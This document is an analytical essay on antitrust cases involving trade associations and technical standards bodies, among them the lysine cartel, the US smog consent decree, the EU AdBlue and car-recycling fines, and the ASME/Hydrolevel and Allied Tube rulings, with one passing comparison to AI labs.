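The informant was Mark Whitacre, the head of ADM's bioproducts division, who was stealing from the company and eventually took at least $9 million. To cover up the theft, he invented a story that Ajinomoto had planted a saboteur in the lysine plant and that one of its engineers had offered to sell the saboteur's name for $10 million. ADM's chief executive believed him and called the CIA, which passed the matter to the FBI. When an agent asked to tap Whitacre's home phone to record the engineer's next demand, Whitacre realized his lie would soon be exposed, so he confessed to it and offered to help investigate price fixing.

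From November 1992, Whitacre made between 120 and 130 tapes. He may also have helped choose a convenient place to record. In a July 1993 call included in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Foreign Co-Conspirator Expresses Reluctance To Meet In The United States*, he suggested meeting in Maui to Mimoto. Griffin said the nearby golf courses helped overcome Mimoto's reluctance to meet on American soil.

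After the FBI raided ADM in June 1995, Ajinomoto began destroying documents in Tokyo, but Mimoto overlooked some at his home and later handed them over. NPR Illinois (2001) reported that the government learned of the crime only because it had an executive-level informant. Without that informant, Whitacre, the false agendas on file in Brussels might never have been exposed.

Three foreign-owned companies and three executives agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $20 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *3 Firms to Pay $20 Million in Lysine Price-Fixing Case* (1996). ADM then pleaded guilty to fixing the prices of lysine and citric acid and paid $100 million, nearly seven times the previous record for an antitrust fine. A jury convicted Andreas, Wilson and Whitacre in 1998. Andreas and Wilson each received 24 months in prison. In 2000 the appeals court upheld their convictions but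 sent the case back for longer sentences, because both men had led the conspiracy. Whitacre was already serving nine years for embezzlement.

The European Commission fined the five producers €110 million, and a court later reduced the total to €103 million. ADM's share fell from €47.3 million to €43.9 million, and ADM lost a further appeal, as the Commission announced in Times Higher Education's *Commission welcomes judgment of the Court of Justice* (2006).

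### How often cartels involve trade associations

Griffin called the lysine cartel "far from extraordinary" and said that many of the international cartels the department had prosecuted used association meetings as cover. The citric acid cartel's senior members also used this cover, holding secret meetings alongside those of ECAMA, a legitimate Brussels association.

Economists have tried to count such cases using records of American prosecutions. Richard Posner, later the judge in the text-messaging case, assembled 989 cases of conspiracy between competitors from 1890 to 1969 for a 1970 study. Hay and Kelley (1974), in *An Empirical Survey of Price Fixing Conspiracies*, examined 65 cases from 1963 to 1972 using internal Justice Department reports. Fraas and Greer published another study of prosecuted cases in 1977.

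Levenstein and Suslow (2002) compared these studies in *What Determines Cartel Success?* and found that trade associations were involved in roughly a third of the cases, mainly in conspiracies with many members. That makes sense, since a large group needs someone to arrange meetings and circulate figures, while a few companies can agree on a price by themselves. Most cartels were small, with fewer than ten members in 79 percent of Hay and Kelley's sample, 64 percent of Posner's and 60 percent of Fraas and Greer's. The lysine cartel had five members and needed an excuse to meet, but it did not need an association to organize it.

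In *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, Levenstein and Suslow (2015) later collected data on 524 cartels that the Justice Department prosecuted between 1961 and 2013. Many cases from the 1960s and 1970s involved associations, which prosecutors often charged with imposing rules that limited competition among all their members. American associations have been much less likely to do this in recent decades, but European associations continued to help companies collude well into this century.

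Antitrust protocols may explain part of the American decline, but prosecutors also changed their targets. In the 1970s and 1980s they broke up many local cartels of small firms, for example in highway construction, and after 1993 they turned more to large international ones. Associations matter most where there are many small firms, so part of the decline could come from the choice of cases.

### Why a third of cartels says little about protocols

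These samples contain only cartels that the authorities caught, and the resulting bias could run in either direction. An association leaves minutes, invoices and employees who can testify, which may make its members easier to catch. But a cartel with a convincing cover may never reach the sample. Levenstein and Suslow warn that prosecutors selected the cases in their data, so the data are not a random sample of cartels.

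The samples also leave out meetings where nothing illegal happened. Suppose 1,000 associations follow a protocol and 10 of them shelter a cartel, while 100 associations have no protocol and 5 of them do. The rate of collusion is 1 percent with a protocol and 5 percent without. But two-thirds of the 15 case files would involve a protocol, so someone who read only those files might conclude that protocols are useless, or even a warning sign. Nobody can calculate the real rates from prosecutions alone, because that requires knowing how many associations of each kind met without breaking the law.

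Even a complete list of cartels would not be enough unless it included the safeguards in force. Levenstein and Suslow recorded each cartel's duration, number of members and industry, but case summaries rarely include whether counsel attended meetings or who wrote the agenda. "Involvement" is also a loose category, covering both an association that tells members what to charge and one whose annual meeting merely brings the conspirators to the same hotel. A count of price-fixing cases will also miss meetings where competitors agree to hold back a technology, as some European car makers did.

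Even if somebody collected all this, the results would need careful interpretation. Associations with cautious members may be the first to adopt a protocol, which would make it look more effective than it is. Others may adopt one only after a lawsuit, which would make it look less effective.

In 1993 the Justice Department expanded its program of not prosecuting the first cartel member to confess. Levenstein and Suslow found no significant effect on how quickly cartels broke up and only weak evidence that fewer formed afterward. An agenda rule at one association would be much harder to evaluate than this national change with a known date.

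### What is known about compliance programs

A compliance program is a company's system for preventing and detecting violations, and it usually covers much more than meetings. Griffin said that many recent applications for leniency began when such a program detected an offense early, and that this had saved one company at least $100 million. His account is evidence that programs sometimes find cartels, but he was an official who wanted companies to confess, and he gave no figure for the programs that found nothing.

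He also said that cartels typically involved senior executives who had received extensive antitrust training, and that some of these executives helped run their companies' compliance programs. Hoffmann-La Roche kept fixing vitamin prices while pleading guilty to fixing the price of citric acid.

One general counsel, whom Griffin did not name, did nearly everything a protocol could require. He had trained the senior executives and set stiff penalties. When one of them reported a planned meeting with a foreign competitor about exchanging technology, the lawyer insisted on going along and stayed with him even on trips to the bathroom. The two companies' executives had been fixing prices together for years, but in front of the lawyer they introduced themselves, exchanged business cards and chatted about their families as if they had never met. Other employees used a code name for the competitor's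 executive when he phoned and the lawyer was nearby.

Griffin advised lawyers to consider that a meeting's agenda and minutes might be fictitious, to ask what executives plan to do in their free time, and perhaps even to check when competitors are traveling. He also recommended unannounced audits of prices and bids. He believed that many of the cartels could not have operated as they did under this much scrutiny. That seems plausible for the lysine producers, who needed to meet every few months, but it was a prosecutor's untested judgment.

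In November 2024 the Justice Department updated the criteria its prosecutors use to evaluate compliance programs in criminal antitrust cases. Prosecutors consider, among other things, whether the program helped detect the violation and how far senior managers were involved. These criteria are sensible, but they don't measure which safeguards work. None of the studies discussed here isolates the effect of meeting rules, so the case for those rules rests mostly on reasoning about how people behave.

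### The case for keeping an honest record

Defenders of protocols can reply that the lysine cartel is the wrong test, because Wilson and Andreas discussed prices deliberately, not for lack of a reminder. A protocol is better suited to an engineer who is explaining a repair and is about to mention when the plant will reopen. The engineer does not want to break the law and will probably be more careful if somebody is taking notes. Mimoto's worry about his name suggests that a record can bother even people who break the law knowingly.

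An accurate record can also help an innocent company. Accurate minutes would have given the text-messaging carriers a stronger defense than pointing to a gap in the customers' evidence.

This second argument is weaker after lysine because investigators now know that an agenda about animal rights can be fake. A company should therefore expect them to look for other evidence that the meeting took place as described. A real discussion of a safety problem usually produces test results, drafts and questions from engineers who did not attend, all of which the lysine producers would also have had to forge. It makes sense to keep those documents with the minutes.

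## Car makers: technical meetings that held back cleaner cars

Genuine test results and drafts can prove that engineers met to discuss engineering, but not that the meeting was lawful, because competitors can also agree to improve their products more slowly. Competition authorities have brought at least three cases against car makers for restraints of this general kind, over smog controls, diesel exhaust and the recycling of scrapped cars. In all three, the makers had legitimate reasons to meet, and the authorities' complaints had little to do with car prices. Someone enforcing the usual list of banned subjects might have found nothing to object to in many of these discussions.

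### The smog case

By the early 1950s it was clear that cars were a major source of smog. American car makers responded with a joint research program, which the federal government encouraged. Under a cross-licensing agreement of July 1955, they shared patents on pollution controls and exchanged technical data through a subcommittee of their trade association, the Automobile Manufacturers Association. According to *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1973), no maker could publish its development data or offer a finished device to the public unless all the others agreed.

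In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the association, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors under section 1 of the Sherman Act. Judge Anderson later summarized the complaint in the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association* (1981). Since at least 1953, the makers had allegedly agreed to:

- develop pollution controls on a noncompetitive basis;
- appraise outside inventors' patents together, and insist that if one maker got a license, the others would get terms at least as good;
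- install new controls only on a common date, which they then agreed three times to postpone;
- restrict publicity about their research.

The most specific allegation was that the makers agreed to delay a device called positive crankcase ventilation. Some unburned gasoline leaks past an engine's pistons into the crankcase, the housing below them. Older cars vented these fumes into the air, while the device feeds them back into the engine. General Motors had developed a version that cost the buyer $5 to $10, according to TIME's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*. Fifteen states sued separately and alleged that in 1961 the makers agreed to keep the device off cars sold outside California until the 1963 model year (State of Washington, *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint*, 1970). They said the makers could have installed it on 1962 models and that some were willing to. The states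 also alleged that the makers agreed in 1962 and 1963 to delay an improved version that California's pollution board had indicated it would require.

The makers denied wrongdoing, and no court ever decided whether they had made these agreements. A grand jury had already investigated for eighteen months without indicting anyone. After eight months of negotiation, the two sides settled through a consent decree, a court order whose terms both sides accept. Judge Curtis of the district court approved it in October 1969. In *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970), he wrote that the government's case rested on a "novel and unadjudicated theory" and that knowledgeable people disagreed about who would win.

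The consent decree made no finding of liability and stated that it was neither evidence nor an admission. Several cities and states had asked for an admission, which would have helped them claim treble damages, but the car makers would not settle on those terms. The case therefore shows what the Justice Department was willing to challenge in 1969, but not whether a court would find an agreement to delay a safety improvement unlawful. The alleged agreement among frontier labs to slow AI raises the same question.

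The lawsuits that followed did not settle the question either. An appeals court had already rejected the plaintiffs' claims for damages, but they also wanted the makers to install pollution controls on older cars at the makers' expense. In 1973 Judge Real dismissed 34 suits, even while assuming for the sake of argument that the makers had agreed to delay. He reasoned that antitrust remedies exist to restore competition, and the plaintiffs had conceded that the makers were now "competing like crazy". Smog might be a public nuisance, but a different body of law covered that.

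The threat of treble damages may therefore be weaker when competitors delay a safety measure than when they fix a price. A feed company that overpaid for lysine can calculate its loss from invoices, but someone who breathed dirtier air for an extra year paid the conspirators no inflated price and may not own a car.

### How sharing research could slow it down

The government offered an explanation of why engineers who share what they know might make slower progress. The Ninth Circuit described this explanation without endorsing or rejecting it.

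Car buyers will rarely pay much more for a car that pollutes less, because most of the benefit goes to other people, so a maker gains little just by selling a cleaner car. But it can gain a lot by finding a better device before its competitors do and persuading regulators to adopt a standard that only it can meet. The other makers then have to buy licenses from it. The chance of selling these licenses and the risk of having to buy them give each company a reason to invest in research.

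Information exchange removes much of that fear. A maker that regularly sees its competitors' unpublished results knows that none of them is about to overtake it, so it can slow its own research to the pace of the industry "laggard" without anyone proposing a delay.

Joint statements to regulators can make this worse. Regulators depend on manufacturers to tell them what is technically possible, and if the manufacturers all give one answer, a regulator may never learn that one of them could do better. According to the 1969 complaint, as reported by TIME, car executives said that putting exhaust controls on all 1966 models would be "technologically impossible". The makers then did it, allegedly because companies outside the industry had developed similar devices.

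There are reasonable arguments for letting car makers work together on pollution. Research is expensive, and a small maker working alone may repeat its competitors' failures or never catch up. Chrysler warned in 1969 that the lawsuit would "inevitably inhibit" such joint work. By 1979 the Justice Department itself had approved a plan for General Motors to give Chrysler two prototype emission control systems and lend it engineers.

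Both arguments can be right, because they concern different information. If one car maker explains why a catalyst cracks at high temperature, the others can avoid the same failure but still have to compete to find a better design. If it reveals that it won't have a working catalyst for three years, the others have less reason to develop their own quickly.

### What the decree let engineers share

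For ten years, the 1969 decree barred the car makers from agreeing to exchange "restricted information", which meant unpublished, confidential information about applied research on pollution controls, or about the controls' development, manufacture, sale or installation. The makers could still share basic research on the causes and effects of emissions, discuss testing methods and equipment, and exchange information about advanced prototypes solely to test or measure them.

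Information stopped being restricted once a company published it. Publication included presentations at meetings called by a regulator and talks to engineering societies whose membership was open to people from outside the industry. An engineer could therefore give a talk at an open conference that would have been forbidden in a closed committee of competitors. This is a good rule for a safety body to copy, because regulators, inventors of competing devices and other outsiders learn about a breakthrough at the same time as the other car makers.

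The decree also barred the makers for ten years from jointly telling regulators whether or when they could meet a standard, unless the agency had authorized the joint statement in writing. They could still file joint statements on test procedures or the scientific need for a standard. The permanent terms banned the alleged agreements and required the makers to license the patents covered by the 1955 agreement royalty-free to any applicant.

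The association's papers help explain why the government cared about the boundary. An appendix to the district court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), a later version of the decree, lists the technical reports that the makers had exchanged. One panel dealt with measurement, and most of its papers covered topics such as how to measure nitric oxide or compare test cycles, much of which the decree would have allowed. But another panel received papers on engines and devices. On December 17, 1968, less than four weeks before the government sued, five companies gave it papers on their emission control systems for 1970. The General Motors paper was a seven-page summary of "proposed" systems.

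Plans for next year's products are a standard example of competitively sensitive information. The list of papers doesn't prove that anyone agreed to delay anything, but each company could see what its competitors expected to install while it still had some time to adjust its own plans.

In 1978 the government asked to extend both ten-year bans. The district court refused, citing the energy crisis and the cost of research, and the Ninth Circuit sent the question back in 1981. The two sides then agreed to let the bans lapse, but the court withdrew its approval that November. *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982), in the Environmental Law Reporter, records that the two sides had not followed the procedure Congress requires for changing such decrees. A revised decree in November 1982 dropped the ban on exchanging restricted information and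 expressly allowed otherwise lawful joint research. It still prohibited agreements to delay installation and required makers to send the Justice Department a copy of any agreement to restrict publicity about their research. The revised decree expired after five years.

A list like the National Mining Association's, which covers prices, costs and future production, would have prohibited little of this. It might have stopped the makers from agreeing on terms for outside patents, but delaying a $5 device from 1962 to 1963 does not change the number of cars produced or meaningfully affect their price. The American Concrete Institute's list comes closer because it includes limits on research and restrictions on product features. Members would still have to recognize that a common installation date is such a restriction, and an engineer may see it as sensible coordination. The usual list lacks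 an explicit ban on agreeing when to adopt a safety measure, what to publish about it, or what to tell a regulator is feasible.

### Diesel exhaust and the size of a tank

Four decades after the smog decree, German car makers were meeting about nitrogen oxides in diesel exhaust. These gases irritate the lungs and contribute to smog. Selective catalytic reduction removes them by injecting a urea solution, known to drivers as AdBlue, into the hot exhaust. The urea forms ammonia, which reacts with the nitrogen oxides on a catalyst to produce nitrogen and water.

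Injecting more AdBlue removes more pollution, up to a point. But the car then needs either a larger tank, which takes up space and adds weight, or more frequent refills. Each maker had to decide how much inconvenience its customers would tolerate for cleaner exhaust.

Engineers from Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, held frequent technical meetings on this technology. In July 2021 the European Commission announced that the companies had used the meetings to collude. They had agreed on the size of AdBlue tanks and how far a car could travel between refills, reached a common understanding of average AdBlue consumption, and exchanged commercially sensitive information on all three. The infringement ran from June 25, 2009 to October 1, 2014, according to JURIST's *European Commission imposes €875 million fine on BMW, Volkswagen* (2021).

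Suppose every maker installs a 16-liter AdBlue tank and a car uses one liter per 1,000 kilometers, so the tank lasts 16,000 kilometers. A maker that wants cleaner exhaust and injects 1.5 liters per 1,000 kilometers will have to enlarge the tank to 24 liters or accept a range of about 10,700 kilometers between refills. If the makers have agreed on both the tank size and the range, they have also limited how much AdBlue a car can use on average, and therefore how clean its exhaust can be.

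The Commission concluded that the companies had removed uncertainty about whether any of them would clean exhaust better than the law required, even though they had the technology to do so. Lawyers sometimes call exceeding the legal requirement "over-fulfilment". Each company knew that the others were unlikely to go much further than the legal minimum, so they did not need an explicit promise to stop there. Autovista24's *Emissions-cartel manufacturers fined by European Commission* quoted Margrethe Vestager, the competition commissioner, as saying the decision was about "how legitimate technical cooperation went wrong". The case did not concern Volkswagen's use of software to cheat on emissions tests, which had become public in 2015.

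The Commission fined the car makers €875 million in total. Volkswagen's fine was €502 million, after a 45 percent reduction for cooperating with the investigation, and BMW's was €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. Reed Smith's *EC imposes €875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers* (2021) notes that the Commission also cut all the fines by 20 percent because its theory of harm was new. The Commission had never before fined companies solely for restricting technical development, according to Slaughter and May's *Competition & Regulatory Newsletter* (2021).

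The new theory had a firm basis in Article 101 of the EU treaty. Unlike section 1 of the Sherman Act, Article 101 gives examples of prohibited agreements, and one is an agreement to limit or control "technical development". The Commission treated the conduct as a restriction "by object", meaning one so likely to harm competition that the authority does not have to prove its effects. It therefore didn't need to show that the conduct had made any car emit more nitrogen oxides.

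Volkswagen objected that the Commission was treating technical cooperation as an antitrust violation for the first time, and that no customer had been harmed. According to DieselNet's *European Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for colluding on urea-SCR technology* (2021), the company was reported to be considering legal action. The objection about harm has some merit because the Commission's announcement didn't estimate the extra pollution. It is less persuasive as a defense, because a company that knows its competitors' plans can't easily prove that it ignored them. All three companies admitted their part, unlike the American makers in 1969, but because they settled, no court tested the Commission's legal theory.

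The Commission had also suspected the makers of similar collusion over petrol cars, but dropped that part of the case because it had insufficient evidence (Competition Intelligence, *Commission fines car manufacturers*, 2021).

### Where the Commission drew the line

Because the decision was new, the Commission also told the makers which parts of their work on AdBlue raised no concern. They could standardize the filler neck (the opening for refilling the tank), discuss quality standards for the fluid, and jointly develop a software platform for controlling the dose.

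A common filler neck lets any pump fit any car, and buyers are unlikely to choose a BMW over a Mercedes for the shape of the opening. A quality standard protects catalysts from contaminated fluid. The software platform is the least obviously acceptable of the three, because the amount of fluid injected determines how clean the exhaust is. Presumably the Commission accepted it because makers can share the underlying code and still set their own doses.

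The American decree of 1969 had drawn a similar line for a different technology:

| | What makers could share or settle together | What each maker had to keep separate |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. decree, 1969 | Basic research on emissions, test methods, published findings | Unpublished applied research, and information about developing or installing controls |
| European Commission, 2021 | The AdBlue filler neck, quality standards for the fluid, a software platform for dosing | Tank size, distance between refills, expected AdBlue consumption |

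In both cases, competitors could work on common problems as long as each remained free to outdo the others. A company can still build the cleanest car on the market if it shares a connector or test method with its competitors, but it largely can't if they have all agreed on tank size and range.

This distinction is useful, but it won't settle every case, because companies tend to design products to pass tests, so a test method can influence what they build. Competition Intelligence thought the Commission would have to explain more clearly which cooperation on green technology was flagrantly anticompetitive and which could have benefits that outweighed the risks. Ashurst's *The car emission cleaning cartel* advised that EU law can allow competitors to cooperate on sustainability, provided the cooperation is not a cover for a cartel. In 2023 the Commission added a chapter on sustainability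 agreements to its guidelines on cooperation between competitors. One condition for treating a shared sustainability standard as low risk is that each company stays free to apply a higher one.

The National Mining Association's list would have been little help at the AdBlue meetings, since tank sizes are neither prices nor production volumes. The American Chemistry Council's ban on discussing companies' design plans for particular products would cover tank sizes. But taken literally, the ban would also cover the filler neck, so engineers who followed it would have to give up some of the cooperation the Commission allowed. After a few meetings, they would probably start treating the ban as a formality.

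The makers needed a rule specific to their work that let them agree on interfaces and tests if necessary, but never on how well a product would perform. They also needed someone who could recognize a violation. A lawyer who hears "16 liters" has no obvious reason to object, and an engineer may know what the number implies without realizing that it is a legal problem. This is another reason to have both in the room and to brief the lawyer beforehand on which technical choices matter to competition.

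### Recycling old cars

EU rules dating from 2000 let the last owner of a scrapped car hand it over for recycling for free, and make the manufacturer cover the cost if necessary. Buyers must also be able to find out how recyclable a new car is. Trade associations ordinarily discuss new laws that affect their whole industry, so ACEA, the European car makers' association, had good reason to discuss these rules.

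The discussions led to two agreements that broke competition law. The European Commission and the British Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) announced their decisions on the same day in April 2025. Under a strategy they called "Zero-Treatment-Cost", the makers had agreed not to pay the companies that dismantle scrapped cars, because they considered dismantling already profitable enough. They also exchanged information about their individual contracts with dismantlers.

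Under the other agreement, as Heart's *Car manufacturers fined £461m for collusion* (2025) reported, the makers would not compete when advertising what percentage of each car could be recycled. The Commission found that they also agreed not to promote how much recycled material their new cars contained, so that buyers would not take recycling into account and makers would feel less pressure to do more than the law required.

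Like the AdBlue agreement, the advertising agreement weakened the incentive to exceed legal standards. In the AdBlue agreement, the German makers had limited how far a car would exceed a standard, while the advertising agreement let makers exceed the standard but not tell customers about it. A company has little reason to spend money on making a car 95 percent recyclable instead of 85 percent if it can't advertise the difference.

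The European cartel lasted from May 2002 to September 2017, according to Reuters' *VW, Stellantis and other carmakers hit with US$495mil EU cartel fine* (2025), and ACEA organized meetings and contacts between the companies. Its British counterpart, the Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders (SMMT), also took part. CAR magazine's *EU and UK fine car makers millions over recycling scandal* reported that the trade bodies chaired meetings and stepped in when a manufacturer was not keeping to the agreement.

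A rule requiring association staff at every meeting would not have helped, because ACEA's staff were helping to run the cartel. They may not have seen the problem, since their job was to find common positions for members, and a shared refusal to pay for dismantling probably looked like another common position.

Renault asked to be left out of the agreement not to advertise recycled material in new cars, and the Commission reduced its fine for that reason. But Renault took part in the rest of the cartel and still had to pay. Its request fell short of leaving a meeting and having the departure recorded.

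The Commission fined 15 manufacturers and ACEA a total of about €458 million. Volkswagen paid the most, nearly €128 million. As in the earlier European case, a participant helped the authorities. Mercedes-Benz, formerly Daimler, again revealed the cartel and avoided a fine of €35 million, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission fines 15 car manufacturers and ACEA €458 million*.

The CMA's *Car industry settles competition law case* lists British fines totalling £77.7 million, including £14.8 million for Volkswagen, £114,000 for ACEA and £46,800 for the SMMT. ACEA's European fine was also small, a lump sum of €500,000 that took into account the separate fines on its members, according to the Commission's announcement, reposted by Auto Recycling World. If a meeting turns out to be illegal, companies therefore can't expect the association that organized it to pay most of the fines.

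Renault pointed out that the practices dated from a time when car recycling was still a young industry, and said they had not harmed consumers financially, according to *Carmakers fined £461m in UK and Europe for not competing*. Drivers may have paid no more for their cars, but dismantlers lost the chance to negotiate with makers individually, and buyers lost information that the makers evidently thought might affect sales. The CMA and the Commission both treated the two agreements as restrictions by object, so neither had to measure these losses.

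Of the agreements in the three cases, the one on dismantlers is the easiest to recognize as price fixing, because the makers agreed on the price they would pay for a service, which was zero. A ban on discussing "prices" covers this, but most lists of banned topics are written for sellers, and an environmental manager discussing a recycling law may not think of the company as a buyer. Texas RE's ban on disclosing sensitive information about vendors would have been a clearer warning, at least once the makers began comparing their contracts.

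The advertising agreement is harder to match to a banned topic on any list. The American Chemistry Council's ban on discussing marketing plans for particular products comes closest, but an agreement not to mention recycling hardly looks like a marketing plan. Members would have needed an explicit rule that each company decides for itself what to tell customers about how far its products exceed a legal standard.

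## ASME and Hydrolevel: a safety code used against a competitor

In 1971 two members of a boiler safety committee used the committee's code, mostly through letters, to hold back another company's product, whereas the car makers had held back their own. The committee belonged to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a nonprofit with more than 90,000 members that published over 400 codes and standards. ASME's codes were advisory, but 46 states and all but one of the Canadian provinces had adopted the boiler code.

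### How one letter condemned a product

A heating boiler that runs low on water can overheat or explode. Paragraph HG-605 of the code therefore required every boiler to have a low-water fuel cutoff, which automatically stops the fuel when the water falls to the lowest visible part of the gauge glass. The gauge glass, on the outside of the boiler, shows the water level.

Justice Blackmun wrote in the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982) that McDonnell & Miller (M&M), a Chicago company, had dominated the market for these cutoffs for decades. M&M's device was a float that dropped with the water and tripped a switch. Hydrolevel, a newcomer, sold a fixed electric probe. Boiling water surges and bubbles, so the probe could briefly lose contact with the water while the boiler was still safe. To avoid needless shutdowns, Hydrolevel added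 a delay of 60 to 90 seconds, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Hydrolevel Corp. v. American Soc. of Mechanical Engineers, Inc* (1981).

In early 1971 an important M&M customer, Brooklyn Union Gas, switched to Hydrolevel. John James, M&M's vice president for research, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that drafted and interpreted the rules for heating boilers. Texas A&M University's teaching case *American Society Of Mechanical Engineering (ASME) Versus Hydrolevel Corp* recounts that James and a colleague took the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, to dinner at the Drake Hotel in Chicago. Hardin was an executive at the insurer Hartford Steam Boiler. The conglomerate ITT had a controlling interest in Hartford and bought M&M within the year.

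James and Hardin drafted an inquiry to ASME, expecting a negative answer. It asked whether a cutoff had to operate immediately when the water reached the lowest visible point, or whether a delay could let it operate after the water had dropped out of sight. This left out a third possibility, mounting the probe higher. If the water falls one inch a minute and the delay lasts 90 seconds, a probe placed an inch and a half above the lowest visible point will stop the fuel just as the water gets there, as the code required.

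Another M&M vice president signed the letter. ASME's procedure was to send such questions to the chairman of the relevant subcommittee, so the committee's secretary, W. Bradford Hoyt, forwarded the letter to Hardin, who had helped write it. Hardin could reply without consulting the subcommittee as long as he treated the reply as an "unofficial communication". He wrote that with a time delay there would be "no positive assurance" that the water would stay above a dangerous level. Hoyt signed the reply without checking it and sent it on ASME stationery on April 29, 1971. M&M then told its salesmen to say that Hydrolevel's cutoff did not meet the code.

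Hydrolevel learned of the letter months later from a former customer, and in March 1972 it demanded a correction. By then James had become chairman of the subcommittee. He stayed out of its discussion of the complaint, but he reported its recommendation to the main committee and suggested a paragraph for the reply. The reply "confirmed the intent" of the first letter, explained that the code did not prohibit time delays, and ended with James's warning that a cutoff with a delay must still act before the water dropped out of sight. The reply was defensible as engineering, but it was unlikely to reassure a customer who had already heard that the device was unsafe.

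Hydrolevel's sales did not recover. After the Wall Street Journal reported on its difficulties in 1974, an ASME committee investigated and concluded that all the society's officials had acted properly. The committee did not know that James had helped write the original inquiry, which he revealed in March 1975 in testimony to a Senate subcommittee. Hydrolevel sued within months. Before the trial, it sold its assets for salvage value, keeping only the lawsuit.

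ASME's volunteers were supposed to take part as individuals, not as representatives of their employers. But in November 1973 an M&M executive recommended keeping James on because of his skill in getting code committees to "'legislate' in favor of M&M products". The executive called this a planned strategy.

Ordinary meeting rules would have caught very little of this. The subcommittee had Hydrolevel's complaint on its agenda in May 1972, and nobody needed to mention prices or production. Accurate minutes would have shown a chairman reporting his subcommittee's vote. A lawyer listening for banned subjects would have had no reason to interrupt.

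### Liability for volunteers

M&M settled for $725,000 and Hartford for $75,000. ASME refused to settle. Its officials believed that the society had done nothing wrong and gained nothing, and that paying would encourage nuisance suits.

The trial judge told the jury that ASME was liable only if it had approved its agents' actions or if they had acted in its interests. The jury still found ASME liable. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict six to three in 1982, but on a broader ground. It held that an association is liable for antitrust violations that people commit with its apparent authority, meaning that the association's own conduct led outsiders to believe they spoke for it. Hardin had that authority because he answered a question about ASME's code as chairman of the subcommittee responsible for it, so ASME was liable whether or not it had approved his answer or benefited from it.

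Blackmun's main argument was about incentives. Suing James and Hardin might deter a few individuals, but only ASME could change how it handled inquiries. If an association were liable only for conduct it had approved, it could protect itself by learning as little as possible about what its volunteers did. A customer will rely on a letter on ASME stationery whether the writer meant to help ASME or M&M.

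The Court did not set the outer limits of this liability. It noted that the case did not involve a challenge to a good-faith interpretation reasonably supported by health or safety considerations, so a committee that honestly warns about a dangerous valve is in a better position than Hardin was. Chief Justice Burger agreed only with the result and would have relied on the jury's finding that ASME had approved its members' conduct, since it had never disavowed it.

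Justice Powell's dissent, which Justices White and Rehnquist joined, is strongest on fairness. ASME received between 20,000 and 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone, and one fraudulent answer exposed it to a judgment of $7.5 million. M&M, which arranged the fraud and profited from it, paid less than a tenth of that. Powell thought ASME was as much a victim as Hydrolevel. He also doubted that any procedure could stop a disloyal volunteer, who could forge evidence to get past a review committee. He warned that ASME might stop answering questions about its codes.

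Powell was right that no procedure will stop every determined liar, as the lysine producers showed. But Hardin only needed ASME to send him the letter and nobody to read his reply carefully, so he did not have to forge anything. He sent copies of the reply to the chairman and vice chairman of the full committee, but there was no sign that either examined it closely. An engineer who did might have noticed that Hardin's second paragraph, which condemned time delays in general, did not follow from his first, which only restated when the fuel had to stop.

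Powell's prediction about inquiries did not come true either. ASME still trains its volunteers to answer them, using a module it last revised in September 2024. His worry about money remains more plausible, since one volunteer's misconduct could bankrupt an association with a small budget.

ASME ultimately paid less than Powell feared. The first jury had put Hydrolevel's loss at $3.3 million. The judge subtracted the $800,000 in settlements and trebled the remainder, for a total of $7.5 million. The appeals court found that excessive and ordered a new trial on damages, where a second jury awarded $1.1 million, or $3.3 million after trebling. Hydrolevel's lawyers' fees, claimed at more than $4 million, were still in dispute when the case settled for $4.75 million.

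### Allied Tube: winning the vote without breaking the rules

Hardin had abused a gap in ASME's procedures. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the companies lost even though they had followed every one of the association's rules.

The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) publishes the National Electrical Code, which most states adopt with little or no change. In 1980 the code approved steel conduit, the tubing that carries electrical wires through walls. Indian Head made plastic conduit and asked the NFPA to approve it too. One of the NFPA's expert panels agreed, which left the decision to a simple majority vote at the annual meeting.

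Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, met with other steel companies and agreed to pack the meeting. They recruited 230 new members and spent over $100,000 on the recruits' fees and travel. Allied's 155 recruits included employees from divisions that sold no electrical products and the wife of a sales director. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when and how to vote. None of the recruits spoke against the proposal, and few had the technical documents needed to follow the discussion. The plastic conduit proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which refused to act because the steel companies had circumvented the rules but not violated them.

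Scientists had reason to worry that plastic conduit might give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire, and the jury found that Allied acted at least partly because it genuinely believed the product was unsafe. The jury still found, under the rule of reason, that Allied had subverted the association's process and unreasonably restrained trade, and it awarded $3.8 million before trebling.

Allied argued in the Supreme Court that its conduct was lobbying. Under the *Noerr* doctrine, named after a 1961 case about railroads and truckers, competitors may jointly ask the government for a law that hurts a rival. Allied said that influencing the electrical code was the most effective way to influence the law, since states adopted the code almost automatically. The Court saw "some force" in this argument but rejected it by seven votes to two, because the association was a private body and many of the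 people voting had a financial interest in the outcome. Following the association's rules was no defense if those rules did not keep such people from biasing the result.

The Court distinguished between persuading decision-makers and controlling the decision. The steel companies could have lobbied legislatures together or presented accurate evidence about toxic fumes to the association. The Court objected because they filled the deciding body with people who shared their interest in keeping plastic out.

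Justice White, joined by Justice O'Connor, thought this distinction would not protect honest critics. A company that argued in good faith against a dangerous product could still be sued for treble damages and have to persuade a jury that its motives were honest. The people who understand a product best usually work for companies that make, sell or use it, and White feared they would stop speaking frankly. Losing their frank advice would be a serious loss for a safety body, but the majority replied that its ruling covered only interested parties who took part in the decision.

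### Who may decide, and who can check the decision

Having counsel attend meetings and keeping minutes does little about either kind of abuse. The two cases show the need for rules about who decides a safety question and how others can challenge the answer.

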